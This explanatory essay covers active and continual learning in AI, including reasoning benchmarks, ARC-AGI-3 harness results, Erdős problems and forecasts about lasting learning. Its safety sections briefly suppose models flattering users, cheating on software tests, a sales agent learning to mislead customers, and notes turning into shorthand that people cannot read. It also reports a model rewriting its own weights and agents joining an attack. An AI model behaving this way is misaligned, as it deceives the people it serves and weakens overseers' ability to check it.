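The best question depends on what the learner already believes. If one cause has a probability of 50% and the other seven share the rest, asking about that cause also yields 1 bit of information. Experiments work the same way, with results in place of answers.

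The calculation assumes that the real cause is on the list. If it is a ninth cause the mechanic hasn't thought of, even perfectly balanced questions won't reveal it.

### AR-Bench

Most tests of reasoning give a model everything it needs to find the answer. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, June 2025) introduced AR-Bench, which leaves out most of the information and lets the model ask for it over 25 rounds. In one task, the model questions five suspects to find a murderer. In another, it asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange story, such as one in which someone receives a letter from a friend dated a week after the friend's funeral. In the third, it guesses a four-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, it learns how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in a different place.

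GPT-4o, a post-trained assistant that does not reason at length before answering, found 35% of the numbers. There are 5,040 possible numbers, and any first guess leaves at most 1,440, or about 930 on average. A short program that listed the remaining numbers and always guessed one of them would finish well within 25 rounds. Undergraduates who tried the tasks did far better than GPT-4o.

In this game, a player sometimes learns more from a guess that can't be right than from one that can. Suppose a player guesses 1958 and learns that three digits are in the right place and the other digit isn't in the number. That leaves 24 possible numbers, because any of the four digits could be the wrong one and any of six others could replace it. If the player then changes one digit and guesses 0958, about 11 numbers will remain on average. If the player instead guesses 1902, which can't be right because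 it changes two digits, about six will remain.

The models in the study often kept guessing numbers with the same wrong digits, so each new guess revealed little. They also asked suspects vague questions such as "Did you notice anything unusual?" when they could have asked whether the suspect had moved the candlestick that killed the victim.

Poor questions were only part of the problem, since GPT-4o misunderstood the answers to its guesses in 61% of the number games it lost. Zhou and colleagues also gave several models the same record of questions and answers, much as the yoked antenna learners received examples that someone else had chosen. The larger models drew more correct conclusions from this record in the story and number tasks, so they were better at using information as well as asking for it.

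Instructions, training and extra rounds did little to help. Instructions written by people made no difference in the story and number tasks, and worsened results in the murder cases. A Llama model trained to imitate questions that had led to progress found none of the numbers. Giving another Llama model 100 rounds instead of 25 raised its success rate in the number task from 8% to 18%, but hardly helped in the other tasks.

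These results come from models that are more than a year old. Zhou and colleagues suggested using reinforcement learning that rewards a model only when its questions lead to the right solution, so nobody has to judge each question separately.

### Games without instructions

AR-Bench gives the model the rules and a goal. In March 2026, however, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of AI, introduced 135 games that come with no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the accompanying paper, describes what a player sees and can do.

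The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt gives a model only the goal of winning the game and instructions for replying. The player has to discover what the keys do, which shapes they control, how objects affect each other and what counts as winning.

The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so a model can't rely on having read that a key opens a door or that green means "go". A player still needs some basic ideas, such as that objects persist when they move and that some of them pursue goals. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learnt. *Schema* (2026), a study of agents that discover the rules of unknown environments, describes this as a test of whether an agent can turn its discoveries into efficient plans.

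The score for each completed level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the player's number of actions, with the result squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the total score and the last contributes five fifteenths. A model that completed only the first three levels would score 40% if it matched the human baseline, but 10% if it took twice as many actions.

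Only actions in the game count toward the score, so a model can think for any length of time between moves. This scoring rewards choosing informative experiments and working out as much as possible from each result. Pressing every key repeatedly until something happens might eventually win a level but would score very little.

The foundation says that humans can solve every game. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels, not that most people could complete any game they were given.

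### From 0.50% to 62.7%

At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The official test stops a model once it has taken five times the median number of human actions on a level, so any level it completes should earn at least about 4%. A total of 0.50% means that Opus 4.6 failed most levels rather than completing them slowly.

Some of those failures may have had little to do with testing ideas. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that a model's results depend more on perception than on planning. The foundation had come to a different conclusion from a game that Opus 4.6 failed completely by itself. The same model scored 97.1% with a harness, which is software that connects a model to a task and controls what it receives. This harness included a strategy designed by people, so the model could evidently read the grid well enough once it had a strategy.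 On another game, however, it scored zero with or without that harness, so the problem may differ from game to game.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose slowly at first and then very fast. The best verified score was still only 1.5% on 30 June (Karten, *Continual Harness*). GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on the standard harness (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). No higher verified score on the standard harness appears to have been published by late November.

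All these models had been through post-training, so their scores can't show what learning from text alone can achieve.

### The same model with two harnesses

On the same day and with the same weights, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. With the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue from it.

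| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did almost as well with no extra reasoning as with the maximum amount. There should be little hidden reasoning to keep when reasoning is set to "none", so much of the gain probably came from keeping more of the conversation, including the results of earlier experiments that Astra needed later.

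OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and use compaction.

The Next Web points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is on the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

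Which of Astra's scores matters more depends on the question. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them all alike. The adapter seems fairer for testing whether a model can discover rules by experiment, since a person playing the game doesn't forget their train of thought after every move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. But the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, changes only what Astra retains. Unlike the harness that helped Opus 4.6, it doesn't supply a strategy.

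### What Astra did in the games

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once models had figured out how a game worked, they tended to play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learnt to finish the games.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note, for instance, listed the order in which to extend and shorten several coloured parts of a mechanism.

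ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It later added rules for combat and then a model of how patrols moved, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is close to the process Herd described. Astra had a provisional idea of how the game worked, checked it against new observations and extended it to cover more of the game.

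Astra's results still call for caution. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no scratch pad and couldn't write programs, so Astra's results with programming tools reflect both the model and the tools. Outsiders also can't tell how much practice Astra had with similar games. ARC Prize found a sign of such exposure in an earlier test of coloured grids, when Gemini 3's reasoning correctly used which number stood for which colour, although nobody had told it.

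For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept most of the games private and made them unlike the public ones. Practice could still have given Astra a good list of possible rules to consider in a new game. A person who has played many video games has the same advantage and must still find out which rules apply. But this possible advantage makes Astra's success weaker evidence about settings where the right explanation is of a kind the model has never encountered.

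In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite way to win. As ARC Prize says, this leaves out much of the complexity of the real world, where results vary by chance and a problem may have no solution.

Astra's results are strong evidence that a current model can test and correct its ideas within a task. They provide little evidence about lasting learning, because what Astra discovers on one level reaches the next only through the harness. The official score measures only the first encounter with each game, so it can't show whether Astra would retain a game's rules a week later.

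### Problems that nobody had solved

The designers of the games knew how to win them, but in mathematics a model can also work on problems whose answers nobody knows. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 such problems. Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996, posed most of them, and all 68 were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 for their difficulty and interest.

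To solve a problem, a model must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It can run calculations and consult a large collection of older papers, but has no internet access. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more in less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets. Reaching all five solutions cost over $220,000. Another 172 attempts on other problems failed.

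These figures may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model might find a valid argument but run out of money while writing it in Lean. OpenAI's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. These later solutions are better evidence of what AI can achieve at all, but Epoch's own test better measures how often a model succeeds, because it fixed the problems in advance and counted the failures.

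### Solving a problem and forming a concept

Someone else had already stated each of these problems. Forming a new concept is a different achievement, which means being the first to find a way of describing or classifying things that helps with more than the case that prompted it. Newton's concept of gravity, for instance, explained tides and falling objects as well as the orbits of planets.

Solving an open problem doesn't always require a new concept. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that mathematicians often solve such problems by combining known techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change that everyone had missed. It can take experts a long time to tell whether a solution introduces a new concept.

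One of Astra's solutions shows why this is hard to judge. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. In 1931, Erdős asked whether the largest of *n* such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest member is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The solution cost $405, which was over the limit, so it did not count towards Astra's official score.

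Astra's argument used linear algebra to build a series of matrices with special properties. While trying to understand it, the mathematician Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in space, and found this more natural. Astra found a construction that people had missed for 95 years, but Bloom's version may be the more useful way to think about it. This doesn't show that Astra couldn't have restated the argument this way, since the test asked only for a valid proof.

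Astra also found several distinct arguments for some problems. On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom identified three different arguments among its six solutions to one of them. Any of these arguments might still consist entirely of familiar ideas. Mathematicians have only begun to study Astra's solutions, so it is too early to say whether the solutions contain concepts that will be useful elsewhere.

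The shorthand that Astra made up for the ARC games is more direct evidence of a model forming something like a concept. Nobody asked for it, and it helped Astra keep track of unfamiliar mechanisms. But it described one game at a time, using familiar ideas such as length, position and rotation, so it was more a new notation than a new way of understanding games.

Adamczewski and Bloom say that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics. Their collection could still be used to look for a new concept, because seven of its 68 problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. They would be surprised if a single insight settled all seven, but they think it's possible. If a model found such an insight in one problem and used it in the other six, that would be much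 better evidence of a new concept than one more isolated proof. Epoch's attempts weren't designed to show this, because each dealt with a single problem.

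## Whether future systems need lasting active learning

GPT-6 Astra's discoveries in unfamiliar games and in mathematics didn't change its weights, so another copy would have to make them again unless someone gave it the notes. Learning can also last without being active. A company could train a model every night on that day's news, for example, without letting it choose what to read. The person in the platypus example both tests their idea of the animal and remembers the result.

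People make different predictions about whether future AI systems will need lasting active learning in practice. Some think more text, larger models and longer inputs will be enough. Herd expects developers to add an active process to language models fairly easily. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks open-ended learning requires a different learning algorithm that keeps changing the system's weights.

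### Longer inputs and written memories

Patel explains the optimistic case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. AI companies train models on millions of tasks with checkable results, hoping that the models will acquire general skills, such as making progress for weeks despite mistakes and unclear instructions. Patel estimates that models are about a millionth as efficient as people at learning from examples in training. But a company pays for training once and then uses the trained model in billions of sessions. On this view, how quickly a model learns within a session matters more than how efficiently it learns in training, and learning within sessions has been getting faster.

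Transformer reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that language models would transform society even if they never learnt continually. That could be true even if Byrnes is right about learning.

A model with fixed weights can carry lessons between sessions by writing them down. After each task, it can write short notes that are included in every later session, such as a customer's preferred language, and longer documents to look up when needed. Suppose a model accepts a million tokens, as Claude Fable 5.2 does, and reserves half of them for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the notes will fill the other half in 50 days. If it can cut the notes to 1,000 tokens a day, the space will last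 500 days. By then its developers will probably have released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them.

Writing good notes is hard because the model has to judge what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't. Developers could train this skill by giving one copy's notes to other copies and scoring the notes by how well those copies do on later tasks. Some of the tasks should be unrelated to the notes, so that the copies learn when to ignore them. Products still had trouble ignoring irrelevant notes in August 2026, when *Coasean economics of agent swarms* reported that Claude would end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search.

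Patel doubts that practice on checkable tasks can cover everything people do at work. A company can give a thousand copies of a model the same programming task, each with an identical copy of the software, and reward those that succeed. It can't send a thousand copies to practise shopping on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Building a replica of each website takes a lot of labour. Patel thinks this partly explains why models have improved more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. If many jobs are hard to rehearse, a system may have to learn them by doing them, and Patel says companies currently discard that experience.

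### An added routine for testing ideas

In 2023, Herd thought an active process might be easy to "bolt on" to language models, and that GPT-5 or GPT-6 generation models might manage it with better memory for past events.

Developers have since achieved part of this with reinforcement learning instead of a fixed script of prompts. It made reasoning models more likely to check their work, and Astra tested and revised its ideas in ARC-AGI-3. This is good evidence for Herd's forecast on problems with a definite solution, but weaker evidence on open-ended subjects, where models monitor themselves less. A model can also test and revise its ideas without retaining what it learns. Herd isn't sure that human-level AI needs lasting memory, but he thinks memory and self-monitoring improve each other, for instance because a model that notices its own mistake has something useful to record.

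### Byrnes's argument that imitation can't produce a learner

In March 2026, Byrnes argued that a system can't acquire open-ended learning by imitating others who learn. His argument has four premises:

1. Open-ended learning permanently changes the learner, and later learning builds on those changes.
2. A model that has learnt by imitation and now has fixed weights can reproduce such changes only in its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates as it reads and writes.
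3. No practical model can reproduce millions of steps of another system's learning in its activations.
4. More text in the input doesn't remove this limit.

If all four are true, a language model with fixed weights can't learn in an open-ended way, however many learners it has imitated.

Byrnes supports the claim about permanent change with examples such as AlphaZero, a program that became an expert at board games by playing against itself. He also says that no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into the expert they might become after 20 years in a field. If a group of brilliant people spent a century cut off from the world, they would develop new sciences and philosophies without being given anything new to read.

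To explain the limits of imitation, Byrnes imagines a network trained on recordings of another program learning the video game Breakout from scratch. The network may come to play as well as the program did in the recordings, but he thinks it wouldn't go on to play far better, as a program that kept learning could. To do so, it would have to carry out the program's whole learning process inside its own activations. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible algorithm and find the right one, but a real network can only become the closest match its design allows.

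To support the last premise, Byrnes imagines a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its input. He predicts that the model would fail at hard questions that go beyond the books, because the books explain each unfamiliar concept in terms of other unfamiliar ones. A person would also be lost at first, but her brain would change as she studied, and a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week might make sense in the sixth.

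This prediction depends on a language model processing each token in a fixed series of layers, where each layer uses the results of the layers below it. Layer 5 can't use what layer 80 computed at an earlier token. If understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, the model has to do all of this within the available layers before it writes the next token.

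Byrnes doesn't claim that language models are stupid or can't become superintelligent. He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight changes, and that future models might match what a group of human geniuses could do in a minute. He also leaves open whether developers could build a system that keeps training a language model on its own experience, since the learning would then come from the training program and not from imitation. He doubts that language models could invent useful concepts and train themselves to use them without outside help, but he doesn't defend that view as part of this argument.

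### Whether writing can replace new weights

One reader replied that a model can overcome its limited number of layers by writing. It can work something out in its last layers, write it down, and then read it with its first layers, so long reasoning allows many more steps. Reinforcement learning could also teach it to write explanations that suit its early layers, to notice when one hasn't helped, and to try another. Byrnes answered that the model's reasoning only adds more text to the textbooks, and that the model would understand its own notes no better than the books unless some text could explain eigenvectors to a newcomer in a single pass through the layers.

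The reply is partly right, as a small calculation shows. The matrix, or grid of numbers, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the pair (1, 1) into (2 × 1 + 1 × 1, 1 × 1 + 2 × 1), or (3, 3). The pair is now three times as long but points in the same direction, so it is an eigenvector of that matrix. A model that had never encountered the word "eigenvector" could do this arithmetic, write down that the matrix only stretches the pair, and use that note in later steps without repeating the calculation.

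Byrnes's objection is stronger when a step depends on many new ideas at once, such as when a mathematician must see which of a dozen unfamiliar concepts might help prove a theorem. Writing also conveys limited information, at most about 17 bits for each token chosen from 100,000, whereas a single training step can adjust billions of weights. Byrnes said that nobody had tried the linear algebra experiment, so it is unclear how much advanced work divides into steps as simple as the one above.

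Other readers pointed to experiments in which a network imitated a learning program and then seemed to learn new tasks itself. Byrnes objected that such experiments often don't distinguish learning a solution from learning how to learn. For example, someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game, and then wins on their own second attempt, has learnt how to beat that opponent. A better test would end the recordings of the learning program while it was still improving, then check whether the network went on to perform better than anything in them.

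In an informal trial, a reader trained a small network to imitate 50 rounds of a method for choosing among slot machines, and reported that it kept learning until round 100. The method needs to track little more than a count and an average payout for each machine. The trial suggests that a network can do a simple kind of learning in its activations, but 100 rounds is far short of the millions of steps that Byrnes has in mind. Lampinen and colleagues' agent, which learnt to experiment by imitation, also had to remember only a handful of results.

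A more promising reply is that a model could update its weights by learning something from its input, writing training material about it, training on that material and repeating the process. Byrnes agrees that this would count as real continual learning, so the disagreement is about whether methods close to today's would work well enough. The phrase "a different learning algorithm" could mean anything from a new loop around existing training to a system quite unlike a language model. One critic shared Byrnes's doubts about in-context learning but said that acting on them had made the critic's own predictions worse. The critic now leans towards betting that occasional fine-tuning (further training on new material) will be enough.

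### What developers expected

In June 2025, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that companies wouldn't solve within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August that there was some evidence the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

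Patel sees robotics as evidence for his view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he points out that people can quickly learn to do useful work with existing robots by remote control, so the hardware can't be the main obstacle. Yet to teach a robot to pick up dishes, developers have to collect examples from a thousand homes, and a system that learnt as people do wouldn't need examples from that many. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed argue more generally that the world is so much more complicated than any agent that the agent's approximations will always need updating.

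The best-known technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which Sutton calls "totally curable". IBM describes three common remedies: mixing old material in with the new, limiting changes to the weights that matter most for old skills, and adding capacity for new ones. Low-rank adaptation, for example, keeps the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition can be the product of a 4,096-by-8 grid and an 8-by-4,096 grid, which means training 65,536 numbers instead of almost 17 million. The method works for small updates, but Transformer compares it to sticking notes in a cookbook, which won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

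Google's Nested Learning lets some parts of a network change quickly while others change slowly. Google demonstrated it with a model called Hope, which had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model forget a little less, and that people still have to prepare its data. He thinks a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and add what it learnt without losing old knowledge. Much of this is the active process that Herd described, and it involves more than retaining information.

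### What systems could do by late 2026

According to *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, continual learning in August 2026 was still "entirely explicit", meaning that software stored text files and was meant to put them into a model's input at the right moment. Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, also thought people were still better than models at continual learning.

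Researchers have made some progress in adding new knowledge to a model's weights. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a method from the Georgia Institute of Technology that uses one model to write news articles, questions and answers for training another. The researchers tested it on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, which no model could have read about. After training with Synapse, Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 54% for a competing method. The advantage was especially clear on questions that required connecting several events. But the trained models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking these up in a database still worked better. Nobody has yet tested using Synapse to continually update a model with real news.

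Synapse is passive, since the model being trained doesn't choose what to learn. An experiment described in a November preprint came closer to lasting active learning. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) explains that researchers gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, practice mathematics problems with graded answers, and a programming workspace without training tools. The model could test a change by running itself up to 20 times, then submit or withdraw it. Its best change raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It withdrew in five of the eight sessions reported for this version of the experiment.

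Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment didn't show whether such gains can build up. Three smaller models either changed nothing or damaged themselves. In related work, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a large gain from such a small change probably means the small model already had much of the ability but rarely used it.

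Companies are also trying to sell this kind of learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of the start-up Engram say they want to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company the way an employee of several years does.

By late November 2026, however, no company appeared to have released a leading model that keeps updating its weights from use, so Douglas's prediction had not yet come true in the sense Patel had in mind. About five weeks of the year were left. "Satisfying" is vague, and someone who counts notes and long inputs as continual learning could say the prediction was partly right. Companies may also have better unreleased systems.

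### Safety if the weights stay fixed

If notes and long inputs are enough, developers can test a model before release and know that the same weights will still be running next month. People can also read the notes and delete harmful ones.

But notes can change what a model does. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd argues that a model with lasting memory will accumulate beliefs and habits, which may change its effective alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intended. Developers who test the model without notes may then learn little about how it behaves after six months in a company. Reading the notes may not solve this, because there may be too many of them, and training that rewards short notes could produce a shorthand that people can't follow.

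Ideas can also spread between copies of a model without changing their weights. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* observes that some agents became leaders almost entirely because of information they came across and shared. A shared memory store could spread a harmful idea the same way and keep it available for longer.

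### Safety if developers add an active process

Herd argues that active understanding brings goal-directedness with it, because people test their ideas for a purpose. He adds that a system that can improve its understanding of anything could also come to understand itself and its situation.

The purpose may be very limited, though. A model that checks an account of the platypus for contradictions is pursuing a goal, but the user may have set that goal, and it ends with the answer. The process doesn't require the model to have any further goal. Herd claims only that such a system has goals in a functional sense. He worries more that if a system lacked goals of its own, people would quickly add them because doing so would be easy and useful. That prediction about developers is plausible, but it doesn't follow from what understanding is.

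Herd also thinks better metacognition could make models safer. A model that checked its conclusions might catch its own mistakes, such as agreeing with users only to please them. It might also notice that a plan to cheat on a software test conflicts with most of its instructions and training. He hopes such models could help researchers compare arguments about AI safety. He fears that if models' metacognition doesn't improve, researchers will rely on answers that are persuasive but wrong.

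The same skills would make models more capable in general, and could speed up the development of dangerous ones. Herd acknowledges this and says that a model with bad aims would pursue them more consistently. A check is also only as good as the judgement behind it. Autolearn's check, for example, passed false passages almost as often as true ones. And if training rewards flattery, a model that monitors itself well might become a more skilful flatterer. Herd's case is therefore strongest for honest mistakes that the model can already detect, and weaker when the standards it checks against are wrong.

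### Safety if systems learn during use

During post-training, developers choose the tasks and the scoring, so they have some control over how a model generalises to situations it wasn't trained on. A system that keeps learning after release gets much of its training from users and workplaces instead. If an AI sales agent learns from its results and closes more deals when it exaggerates, it may exaggerate more, and it may also learn that misleading people is acceptable in other work. Its developers would not have chosen to teach it that, and might not know it had learnt it.

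Existing safeguards would also become less reliable. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, unchanging base model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Developers sometimes remove dangerous material from training data, but a system could encounter and learn it later. Liu adds that when several learning systems run at once, it can be hard to tell which one caused a mistake.

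These problems don't rule out learning during use. A company could collect experience during the day, update a copy of the model overnight, and release the copy only after testing it. It could keep old versions as backups and limit how much any update can change the model. Developers could also correct bad behaviour sooner than they can now. But tests take time and can miss problems, and competitors may gain by updating more often. If a model learned separately for each customer, the company would have thousands of versions to test.

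If Byrnes is right, the need for a new algorithm might delay the most capable systems, and some of what researchers learn about the safety of language models may not apply to those systems.

### Observations that would favour one forecast

Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complains that people talk about how smart agents are but not about how much they learn. Suppose one agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks on its first day in a company and 70% a year later, while another goes from 50% to 80%. A test on the first day would rank the first agent higher, even though only the second one learns.

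A version of the linear algebra experiment would distinguish the forecasts more directly. Researchers could invent a field with its own interlocking concepts, much as the Synapse team invented events, and write textbooks about it. They would then give a model problems that the textbooks don't solve, under several conditions:

- If the model succeeds with just the textbooks in its input, long inputs are probably enough.
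- If it succeeds only with a routine for testing the concepts and keeping notes, the result favours Herd.
- If it succeeds only after training on the textbooks and its own exercises, Byrnes is right that context can't replace new weights, but existing training may be able to supply them.
- If it fails even then, and a new kind of learner succeeds, the case for a different algorithm is much stronger.

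The forecasts also differ about what will happen to ordinary products:

| Observation | Text, scale and long inputs suffice | An added active process is the main need | A different algorithm is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with fixed weights works in one company for a year, keeping notes | It keeps improving | It improves much faster if it tests its ideas | It stops improving as unfamiliar ideas build up |
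| Developers add a routine for checking and questioning | The benefit shrinks as models grow | Large gains across many subjects | Gains mainly with familiar concepts |
| A model repeatedly trains on its own work with today's methods | Little benefit beyond notes | Gains build up if it checks its work well | Gains soon stop |

Researchers could begin to test the last row by taking the model that edited its own weights and starting each session from the weights the previous session produced.
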